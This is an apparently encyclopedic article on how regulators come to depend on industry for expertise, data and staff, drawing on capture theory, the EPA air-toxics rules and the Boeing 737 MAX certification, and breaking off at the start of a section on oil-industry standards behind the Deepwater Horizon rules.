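# Regulators' dependence on industry for expertise, data and staff

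## How an overseer comes to depend on the industry it oversees

Regulators write detailed rules for an industry, license its products and inspect its firms. The people who know most about how an aircraft, a loan book or a pesticide behaves usually work for the company that makes or owns it, and government agencies can rarely match their expertise. Most agencies therefore borrow engineers from industry, rely on company test results and adopt specifications that the industry wrote. The same is now happening in artificial intelligence. Governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models and advise on them, usually without the power to regulate, and have staffed them partly with people from AI companies.

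Industry supplies its overseer with people, data and rules. Regulators hire some people from industry, and the movement of staff in both directions is known as the "revolving door". Others come on secondment, a temporary posting after which they return to an employer that often kept paying them. Sometimes people do the regulator's work while still at the firm. Under delegated certification, the regulator authorises a company's own employees to determine on its behalf that the product meets the rules. The data are test results, cost figures and internal records that only the firm can produce. The rules are mostly technical standards, detailed specifications that an industry or standards body writes and that a law may then adopt or refer to.

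An overseer depends on an industry when it cannot do its job without the industry's expertise, data or staff. Dependence differs from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry at the public's expense, with or without corruption. Either can occur without the other. An agency may need a company's data for every decision and still decide well, and an agency that needs nothing from an industry may favour it because a minister wants it to.

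Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, told US senators in 2010 that agencies must cooperate with firms to get information, compliance, political support and guidance, and that this cooperation sometimes turns into capture. According to his testimony in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protecting the Public Interest* (2011), this can happen when officials get distorted information, fear the backlash from taking on a powerful group, or start to see the world as the industry does.

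Much of the disagreement over regulatory capture arises because people use the word "capture" in two senses. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, separates the description that regulated firms have substantial influence over an agency's policy from the accusation that the agency has failed to serve the public as the legislature intended. Evidence that an agency is close to industry supports the description but is not enough to establish the accusation.

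### Information capture

In older theories of capture, officials act out of self-interest, bending the rules in return for political support, a bigger budget or a later job in the industry. Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes a form of capture that does not require such rewards. In what she calls information capture, a party gains control over an agency's decisions through excessive information and the burden of dealing with it. She focuses on American federal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule.

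The dependence begins with the lack of limits on what companies can send to federal agencies. A company can submit as much material as it likes, however technical, without paying any of the cost of reading it. Appeals courts, by contrast, have rules on the number of pages, margins and even font size in lawyers' filings. Wagner calls the lack of such limits at agencies "filter failure".

The law requires the agency to "consider" every submission, and a court may strike down a rule if officials failed to address a serious point. Wagner, in *Holding Tight to the Reigns in Harnessing Industry Influence*, cites the 2003 case *Arteva Specialties v. EPA*, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost because it had not adequately answered the industry's concerns about cost.

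A public-interest group with a few staff must work through the same thousands of pages as the officials to find out whether it has a stake in the matter. The more technical the dispute becomes, the harder it is to explain to donors why they should fund the work. As its costs rise and its income falls, the group drops out, sometimes halfway through. The officials then face a single well-funded party with no opposing group to check its facts, and any threat of a lawsuit comes mostly from that party. They may resist on many points and still give way on some. When time is short, Wagner writes, even officials who joined out of conviction may feel relieved if the industry drafts the text.

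Unlike the capture described in older theories, this kind works even on officials who are determined to resist it, and it need not be deliberate, since Wagner also counts inadvertent flooding. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, uses the term "informational capture" more loosely, for cases in which regulators get most of their information from one side, whatever the volume. The distinction matters outside the United States. Flooding is much less effective where no court can overturn a decision for an unanswered comment, but a firm can still be the regulator's main source of information.

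### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

To see whether rulemaking tilts this way, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, followed ninety EPA rules from start to finish. The agency issued the rules between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air emissions from large plants, and each covers one branch of industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The sample includes nearly all the rules of this type. The researchers chose the EPA partly because observers regard it as resistant to influence through jobs, gifts and friendships, so any tilt would more likely come from the procedure than from easily influenced staff. Law students used the agency's index of documents for each rule to code who had contacted the agency, how and when.

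The imbalance was greatest before the public had seen a proposed rule. Ahead of each proposal, the EPA logged an average of just under 180 contacts with outside groups. About 170 of these, or roughly 95%, were with industry. Of the industry contacts, 84 were informal (meetings, calls and letters) and 86 came from the agency's own formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts, and public-interest groups averaged 0.7, less than half of 1% of the total.

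Half of the industry's contacts arose because the EPA had asked. Wagner and colleagues quote an official who told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese that the agency brings firms in early because it would otherwise write ridiculous rules, since "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Coglianese also interviewed a company employee who had led a nine-month effort to write a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and gave it to the agency before the official process had properly begun. He thought it had a tremendous impact.

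Formal comments were also lopsided, though less so. Industry filed 81% of them and public-interest groups filed 4%. Industry commented on every rule, while public-interest groups commented on 48%. A party that files no detailed comment generally cannot challenge the rule in court later. An earlier study of forty rules at four agencies found a smaller gap, with 57% of comments coming from business and 6% from public-interest groups.

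On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA changed the text in response to 13. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules that drew more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56).

The contact counts are more reliable than these results. The EPA was not required to log early contacts, but former employees told the researchers that it logged them regardless of who was calling. The coding of changes records their direction but not their size. The EPA seldom named the commenters, so the researchers had to assume that requests to weaken came from industry. Agreement between coders was also poor on some measures, as low as 0.36 on changes in favour of public-interest groups, against a benchmark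 of 0.75. A high share of weakening changes could also have an innocent explanation. An agency that knows little about coke ovens will propose some requirements that make no sense, and dropping them counts as weakening.

Public-interest groups were also involved. Sixty-six of the ninety rules came out under court orders that followed lawsuits over missed deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues expect that public-interest groups brought most or all of those suits. A deadline suit is cheap because it turns on whether the law set a date and whether the agency missed it, which takes no technical knowledge of the industry. Wagner's theory would predict that the groups fought over the timing of the rules because they could not afford to fight over the content.

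The part of the theory that relies on the courts has less support. Wagner found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts reviewed only 8% of these same ninety rules. The low figure does not refute her account, because the threat of review can influence an agency even when no review follows. But it leaves open how much of the EPA's flexibility came from fear of judges and how much from its need for the industry's knowledge.

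### What biased advice is worth

An agency might do better to ignore firms that supply self-serving information. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard economic model for this question in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the model, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker needs to know, but the two want somewhat different things. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check it.

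Suppose a firm advises a regulator, which sets the safety margin for a product. The product's risk lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the firm knows it. The regulator wants a margin equal to the risk. The firm pays for the margin and wants it 0.1 lower. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the margin and its own ideal.

The regulator cannot rely on exact reports here. If it believed them, a firm with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4 and get the margin it wanted. A regulator who expected this would add 0.1 to every report, the firm would then understate its risk by 0.2, and so on until the regulator could learn nothing from the reports.

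The regulator can believe a vaguer report. Suppose the firm says only whether the risk is below or above 0.7, and the regulator sets its margin at the middle of the reported range, either 0.35 or 0.85. At a risk of exactly 0.7, the firm wants a margin of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no preference. It prefers 0.35 at any lower risk and 0.85 at any higher risk, so telling the truth suits it in every case.

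The dividing line between a "below" and an "above" report has to be at 0.7. If it were at 0.5, the regulator would set 0.25 after a "below" report and 0.75 after an "above" report, and a firm with a risk of 0.55, which wants 0.45, would do better by falsely reporting "below". In general, the line for a two-way report is at 0.5 plus twice the gap in aims. When the gap reaches 0.25, the line reaches 1, so "below" covers every possible risk and the regulator learns nothing from the firm's report. The regulator then sets 0.5.

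| Gap between the firm's and the regulator's aims | The most the firm can credibly say | Regulator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the exact risk | 0 |
| 0.05 | one of three ranges, divided at about 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | below or above 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | below or above 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | nothing | 0.083 |

So biased advice is still informative. At a gap of 0.1, it removes more than 60% of the error the regulator would make alone. It becomes less useful as the two sides' interests diverge, and useless well before they are completely opposed. In the example, the regulator sets 0.35 seven times in ten and 0.85 three times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average risk. The firm's bias therefore makes the margins less precise but does not lower them on average.

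That result assumes the regulator knows exactly how far the firm's aims differ from its own. In practice it has to guess. Wagner reports a review of twelve regulations in which the early estimates of compliance costs were at least double the actual costs in eleven cases. An agency could correct the estimates by halving them only if each were exactly double the actual cost. For the 1974 US workplace standard on vinyl chloride, the forecast was over $1 billion and the actual cost was $228–278 million, so halving the forecast would still have left a figure far too high.

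*Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai 2016) proposes that agencies make use of biased advice by starting from a position harsher than the industry can accept, so that firms have to produce evidence to soften it. Wagner agrees that firms hold useful information but doubts that they would respond as hoped, because a firm facing a harsh proposal can instead lobby Congress or sue on grounds that need no data. Much of the evidence firms do submit will fall in a grey area between false and reliable, and agencies will have to spend scarce staff time assessing it.

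### Complexity and culture

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the regulator can act without the firm, though badly. The political scientist Nolan McCarty asks what happens when the regulator has no expertise of its own, first in a chapter on financial reform, *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), and then in a paper with a formal model, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In McCarty's model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. The policy area is complex, meaning that only the firm knows what each policy would do, and the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself.

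In McCarty's account, the outcome moves towards what the firm prefers as complexity grows. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also puts less effort into regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will turn that investment against it. Appointing tougher officials may therefore fail to cure dependence, because they may learn less. The argument is theoretical, so it shows that regulation can tilt towards industry even when officials act in good faith, but not how often this happens.

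*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the volume that carries McCarty's chapter, argues that a regulator who honestly pursues the public interest in a complex field may look captured. Relying on the industry may even be the public's best option if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated. Moss and Carpenter also argue that in American drug regulation, the information that regulation itself brings in outweighs the problems complexity creates. An agency that can refuse approval until it sees the evidence is in a much stronger position than one that can only request it.

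McCarty's regulator keeps its own views, whereas *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (James Kwak, 2014) considers regulators whose views have changed. Kwak argues that theories of the selfish official and of the public-spirited one both treat officials as rational, and so overlook how the people around them influence their beliefs. In cultural capture, regulators come to see things as the industry does through shared background, status and daily contact. According to a summary of Kwak's argument in ProMarket, an online magazine on business and politics, they lean towards the views of people they regard as part of their own group. They also defer to people of high status, and social ties influence them too. No one needs to offer them anything, because they sincerely believe that what helps the industry helps the public.

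Kwak's examples come from American banking. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, claiming that the late fees on her credit card broke California law. While the case was in the courts, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that defined late fees as "interest". Under federal law this meant that only South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card business, could restrict them. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the OCC.

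In 2003 the OCC proposed rules that would override more state law, and it received over 2,700 letters in response. Excluding form letters, the great majority opposed the plan, including most letters from every category of sender except one part of the banking industry. The OCC made some changes but kept the core of the plan.

Information capture cannot explain that episode, because opponents turned up in force and the agency still sided with the banks. Shared beliefs might explain it, since many officials of the period thought that freer markets would make credit cheaper and easier to get. But Kwak allows that the OCC may simply have read the statute that way, and he accepts that many such policies were open to reasonable disagreement when officials adopted them. In a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he concedes that he cannot isolate the effect of cultural capture,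 because regulatory decisions have too many causes and nobody collects data on social ties such as whose children go to school together. Secondments and job moves, by contrast, leave records that researchers can count.

### What counts as proof

Many claims of regulatory capture followed the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, and Carpenter and Moss responded in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) by calling for stricter evidence. They define regulation as captured when it is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture must therefore give a falsifiable account of what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough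 to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A regulator's closeness to an industry does not prove capture, and neither does the industry's success. Carpenter and Moss treat the best-known document in the field as a warning against such inferences. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would in time adopt the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of early capture, but it is a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter.

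The Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927 is a similar case. According to Moss and Carpenter, the historical record contains essentially no evidence for the common explanation that existing stations quietly influenced the decision to keep out competitors, and listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the refusal.

The air-toxics rules pass only part of the test. Industry clearly acted, and the official with the 300-page draft clearly meant to influence the result. The Clean Air Act provides a natural standard for the public interest, because it required the EPA to hold existing plants at least to the average achieved by the cleanest 12% in their category. But a count of changes that weakened a draft does not show whether the final limits fell short of that standard. Wagner and colleagues established a severe imbalance in who gets heard. It is reasonable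 to suspect that the public was harmed, but their data cannot settle the question.

The requirement of intent is the most contentious part of Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture. Wagner's information capture can happen when nobody is trying to manipulate anything, and Kwak's bankers may believe what they tell officials. Neither would count as capture under the test unless someone in the industry had knowingly pushed policy off course. Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real cases, and argue that false alarms are currently far more common. Missing those cases is a serious drawback when an agency depends on industry, because dependence can lead a regulator off course without anyone intending it.

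Shapiro would reverse the burden of proof. If an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated firms favour, he would presume capture unless the agency or the firms could show that the agency did the best it could. Most protective statutes require an agency to protect the public as far as is reasonable, he argues, while firms can be expected to want as little stringency as possible, so consistent agreement between the two needs explaining. This approach is fairer to the public but harder on agencies in complex fields, where McCarty's model predicts consistent agreement even when officials are honest. Shapiro's presumption is best used to decide when to investigate an agency, and Carpenter and Moss's test to decide whether the agency has been captured.

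Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a rule brings benefits worth 100 and costs 60. If industry influence takes away 30, the public is still 10 better off than with no rule, and Moss and Carpenter would call the capture weak. If influence takes away 50, the rule does net harm and the capture is strong. Weak capture calls for repairs, such as independent experts or officials whose job is to argue the other side. Only strong capture justifies scrapping the rule or replacing the agency. Moss and Carpenter suspect strong capture is rare.

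## Boeing employees certifying Boeing aircraft: the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it, but manufacturers' employees do most of the checking. Federal law lets the agency delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate to a qualified private person. Large manufacturers do this work through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in which the company sets up a unit of its own staff, called "unit members". Company managers supervise them, though FAA policy requires the company to keep them free from undue pressure. The outside assessors now working inside some AI companies, by contrast, are employed by other organisations.

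The FAA delegates certification work because it has much to certify and few specialists. Between 2013 and 2017, FAA certification staff issued 4,173 approvals of modifications to existing aircraft, 10,340 approvals of new parts, and 1,809 airworthiness directives, which order owners to correct unsafe conditions (U.S. Department of Transportation [DOT], 2020). The FAA has routinely delegated more than 90% of the work on large airliner projects for several decades, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*. In May 2012 a joint government-industry report urged the FAA to expand delegation to keep up with new technology (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2015). Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX the following month.

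After two MAX aircraft crashed, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), found that about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. This ratio of 33 to one somewhat exaggerates the gap, because certification was a small part of the job for some ODA members. Only 24 of the 45 FAA staff were engineers, and six of those were senior. The office had to audit the ODA and also make the safety findings that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two FAA technical staff, some of them new engineers with limited airworthiness experience.

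### MCAS during certification

The 737 dates from 1967, and the MAX is its fourth generation. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer updating an approved design must show that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, meet the safety rules. The FAA does not reassess the rest. Much of the paperwork for the MAX was therefore revised from documents for the previous 737.

The MAX had new engines, and its aerodynamics put it at risk of failing the FAA's handling requirements in tight turns at high speed. To address this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS acted without any command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air.

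During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover that case. The change raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The larger limit made safety depend much more on how fast the pilots reacted. FAA guidance for test flights allowed a pilot one second to notice a malfunction and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so a false activation would move it just over one degree in those four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome. At that rate, an activation limited to 0.6 degrees would end by itself after just over two seconds, but one limited to 2.5 degrees would continue for about nine, and MCAS could then activate again. In 2016 Boeing's revised hazard assessment concluded that a pilot who took more than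 ten seconds to react would be unable to regain control, with catastrophic results.

Boeing did not send the FAA that assessment or an earlier analysis in which its engineers classed the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely. These details come from a timeline the Inspector General compiled in 2020, as reported by The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington State. The table combines that account with the findings of the international team.

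| Document or official | Took account of the stronger MCAS? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's revised hazard assessment | Yes | Boeing kept it inside the company |
| Certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment | No | Boeing did not update them to describe the low-speed function |
| FAA test pilots | Yes | They knew of the change from flying the aircraft, but key certification engineers did not |
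| FAA engineer reviewing the system safety assessment | No | The engineer recommended handing oversight of the system to Boeing |
| FAA official who dealt with the flight manual | No | The official agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from it |

Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. Southwest Airlines, an important early customer, wanted its 737 pilots to fly the MAX without simulator training, and a new flight-control system might have led the FAA to require that training. According to the minutes of a June 2013 company meeting, Boeing officials decided to present MCAS as a modification of an existing system. The Los Angeles Times article *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) adds that Boeing had initially told the FAA that MCAS would not activate often, so the agency did not review it in detail.

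The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on. According to the Inspector General, it had delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans by late 2013, 79 of 91 three years later, and all of them by March 2017. The international team put the initial share somewhat higher, at about 40%. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated those too. Boeing's employees thus gave final approval to the compliance work, and the FAA issued the certificate on 8 March 2017.

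### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor the day before, and its false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to hold it up. The same thing had happened on the aircraft's previous flight, but an off-duty pilot on the flight deck recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain of that flight did not record the use of the cut-out switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

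The FAA soon reminded airlines of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and in January 2019 it began its own detailed analysis of MCAS. Several of its certification engineers told the Inspector General that this was the first time anyone had given them a full picture of how the system worked. FAA managers were still reviewing the resulting report on 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. False sensor readings had again triggered MCAS, which activated four times during the flight. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash.

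Both crews faced a system that a single faulty sensor could trigger repeatedly and that the FAA had agreed to leave out of the manual. Poor maintenance and gaps in training may also have contributed. Investigators found that photographs the Lion Air mechanic supplied as proof of the sensor repair showed a different aircraft.

### Missing expertise and withheld information

Much of what the FAA did not know about MCAS was information Boeing had not given it. The official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual and the engineer who reviewed the safety assessment both believed the system was still as Boeing had first designed it. Both may have been capable of judging the stronger version. The international team thought that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded an "issue paper", a formal record of how the agency and a manufacturer settle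 an unusual question. That work would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The FAA made rapid progress after the first crash once it asked detailed questions, which also suggests that its engineers could have understood the system earlier.

Boeing was not always required to share information with the FAA. It treated its sensor-failure analysis as an internal document, and certification rules did not require the FAA to review it. The hazard information Boeing did submit was a summary that left out the underlying assumptions, and it came too late for the agency to influence the design.

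The assumption that pilots would react in four seconds came from a lack of expertise. Boeing took the figure from the FAA's guidance, so full disclosure by the company would not have corrected it. The international team found no studies to support the figure, and part of it dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of practising airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events the pilots expected. The guidance was also about test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The FAA had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, who might have challenged the figure.

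Part of the failure was poor communication within the FAA. Its test pilots knew in the summer of 2016 that Boeing had extended MCAS, but the FAA engineers assessing the system's safety did not.

The shortage of staff also made it easier for Boeing to keep information from the agency. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports the Inspector General's finding that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify which changes from earlier models were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. With two technical staff for each aircraft programme, the agency had little capacity to look for things Boeing had not flagged. Unlike many overseers, the FAA could have refused the certificate until Boeing explained the system, but to do so it had to know that there was something to ask about.

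### Pressure on employees who act for the FAA

Delegation could still have worked if the unit members had raised concerns. They had access to Boeing's internal documents, and some had the technical knowledge, but they worked for a company with a schedule to meet. In 2015, during the MAX certification, the Inspector General reported, based on a survey, that many Boeing engineers acting for the FAA felt undue pressure from their managers. The 2021 audit described cases in which managers pushed for quick findings of compliance without allowing enough time for review, and concluded that the ODA was not adequately independent. It also recommended examining the conflict of interest that arises when the same engineers decide design details and then assess them for the FAA.

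Unit members also could not easily take a problem to the FAA. The international team found that Boeing's procedures required members to try to resolve problems inside the company first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only on technical questions about how to show compliance, and then had to give the company a summary of the conversation.

Boeing's own surveys suggest the pressure has eased. Aviation Week reports that 40.1% of unit members who responded described interference in their work in 2019, compared with 13.9% in 2022. The share worried about retaliation for reporting interference fell less, from 37.1% to 24.1%.

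| Survey of Boeing unit members | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Conducted by | Boeing | Integrity Lab, a firm Boeing hired |
| Response rate (of about 1,000) | 60% | 71% |
| Encountered or perceived interference | 40.1% | 13.9% |
| Some concern about retaliation | 37.1% | 24.1% |

The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because a different organisation ran the second and worked with the FAA on new questions. Employees who fear retaliation may be reluctant to answer a survey that their employer commissioned, so the true figures could be higher in both years. In the later survey, roughly 100 of about 710 respondents reported that they had met or perceived interference while acting for the government.

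### The defence of delegation

Delegation is older than the MAX, and the international team noted that most aviation authorities use it. The team concluded that with adequate oversight the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". Its chairman, Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident-investigation board, pointed out that American airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. He put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. An agency that did all the certification work itself would need far more engineers, and would have to recruit many of them from the companies it oversees.

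The safety record shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, but delegation may not have made it safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the decades in which manufacturers' staff did most of this work. The record is also weak evidence about new kinds of system, since most aircraft approved in those decades did not have software like MCAS. Delegation on the MAX also went further than usual. The international team observed that the FAA did not generally delegate the acceptance of certification plans, and that other authorities had published criteria for which items a manufacturer must bring to them, usually based on how critical or novel the items are. The team could not tell how the FAA's Boeing office chose what to look at.

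The DOT Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The Republican leaders of the House Transportation Committee, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, agreed in a statement carried by AJOT, but said Boeing and the FAA had relied on assumptions that now needed re-examination. After an 18-month investigation, the committee's Democratic majority staff argued in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that if an aircraft could meet every rule and still crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. They blamed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" on regulatory capture.

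The evidence for capture is mixed. The 2013 minutes are strong evidence of the intent that Carpenter and Moss require, since Boeing officials chose how to describe MCAS so that the FAA would not ask for more training. But an agency that approves a system because it does not know what the system does has been misled, which is different from putting the manufacturer's interests first. The case against the FAA is stronger on delegation, because the agency made those decisions itself. It delegated approval of the MCAS safety documents and all the remaining plans to Boeing while its own auditor was warning about pressure on the people who would approve them. A shortage of engineers could explain this just as well as loyalty to Boeing could, and the international team concluded that understaffing may have contributed to the small number of FAA specialists on the project.

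### The 2020 law and the return of Boeing's powers

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tried to strengthen the link between unit members and the FAA. The agency must now assign advisers with suitable expertise to unit members at makers of large airliners and their engine suppliers. Boeing's safety chief told Aviation Week that every member of its unit had a named FAA contact. The act also allows larger fines. According to HSToday, Boeing paid $1.21 million in 2021 to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure on unit members. In June 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the usual five, and asked for specific improvements to prevent pressure and interference.

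The agency also took back from Boeing the final check on each finished aircraft before delivery, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, after production defects, for the larger 787 in 2022. Boeing's unit kept its role in approving designs, the function that had failed with MCAS.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. There were no serious injuries. Flying's *DOT Audit* attributes the accident to improper installation. The aircraft was a few months old, so it left the factory while FAA inspectors, rather than Boeing's, were issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates. The FAA's final check did not prevent the accident because a defect hidden behind a cabin panel is hard to find on a finished aircraft.

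The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit requested by congressional committee leaders and published in October 2024, judged those processes "not effective". AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports that the FAA had set no criteria for deciding when to return delegated authority to Boeing. The FAA had also failed to enforce its requirement that Boeing supply enough detail about allegations of undue pressure. Of 34 such allegations, 15 had stayed unresolved for more than a year, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2024). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) disclosed a May 2024 survey of Boeing employees in which only 47% of respondents answered favourably to the statement that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. The survey covered employees generally,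 not only unit members.

A panel of experts required by the 2020 law reported in February 2024. The FAA accepted all 53 of its recommendations, according to *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (FAA, 2024). Forty-four were addressed to Boeing, seven to the agency and two to both.

From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks performing the final checks on the 737 MAX and 787. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the two sets of inspectors made similar findings, and in July 2026 the agency returned full authority to certify the jets to Boeing. The alternation gave the FAA a direct comparison that it had lacked in 2024. The test was limited because Boeing's inspectors knew that the agency was comparing them, and neither group could easily see defects already covered during assembly. The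 FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said government inspectors would now have more time to look for problems earlier in production, where the door-plug error occurred. By then the agency had also raised its limit on 737 MAX output, imposed after the door-plug accident, from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

In October 2026 the FAA certified the largest version, the 737 MAX 10, after years of delay. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), the approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. The Inspector General lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as still open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule, under which Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to an old aircraft.

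## Oil-industry standards in offshore drilling rules: Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling in the United States, sent out its own inspectors, unlike at Boeing, where company employees applied the government's rules. But the oil industry had written many of the rules that MMS inspectors enforced. The agency took much of its technical rulebook from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which sets standards for the oil industry and is also its main lobby.

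On 20 April 2010 the rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo, under about 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana. BP directed the work as operator, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement. Oil and gas entered the well, rose to the rig and exploded, killing 11 workers. More than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. President Obama appointed a national commission, known as the Oil Spill Commission, to investigate. In January 2011 it blamed a series of identifiable mistakes by the three companies, and added that neither industry nor government had adequately addressed the risks of drilling in deep water.

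### How a private standard becomes law

Incorporation by reference lets an agency make a privately written document binding by citing a specific edition of it in a rule, without printing the text. Once the rule is issued, the standard has the "force and effect" of law, as Truthout's *US Agency Let Oil Industry Write Offshore Drilling Rules* explains. The European Union's method for AI is weaker because following an approved standard is only one way to comply.

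API publishes many of its documents as recommended practices, which describe what a company "should" do. One MMS rule made some of these recommendations legally binding by requiring companies to meet or exceed API's practices for inspecting blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that can shut a well at the sea floor. Only the edition cited in a rule is binding, so when API revises a standard, the old edition remains the law until the agency completes another rulemaking.

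MMS had good reasons to use industry standards. A 1995 law tells federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical, and API could call on the engineers who designed and ran the equipment. Using API's records, Eilperin and Higham (2010) reported in the Washington Post's *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure* that MMS had adopted at least 78 industry standards. A news story carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists reported that the offshore rules included nearly 100 API standards.

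API had supplied the language for one such rule, on managing pressure in older wells, which became final two weeks after the blowout. MMS had received two favourable comments on it, one from BP and one from the Offshore Operators Committee, an industry group. In the published rule, MMS mentioned BP's part in developing the standard.

Other people who wanted to comment on such rules first had to get the standards, which API sells under copyright. The environmental group NRDC complained in *MMS And Public Transparency* that the alternative to paying was a trip to MMS headquarters or the National Archives. When staff at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, took up the government's offer to show them some API standards at an office in Virginia, the government did not seem to be expecting anyone, according to the group's *Big Oil Rules*. In Wagner's account of information capture,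 public-interest groups drop out because there is too much to read, whereas here they had trouble getting access to the standards in the first place.

The Oil Spill Commission objected most to API's double role. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Commission's report, describes an organisation with real technical expertise that regularly opposed rules likely to raise its members' costs. Industry officials told the Commission that API's proposed safety standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. The Interior Department based its own rules on API's standards, so the federal rules had the same weaknesses. This evidence is testimony, and the Commission did not compare API's standards with the industry's best practice. The claim is still plausible, because an organisation that works by agreement among its members will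 struggle to adopt a standard that some of them would fail.

### The gaps that mattered at Macondo

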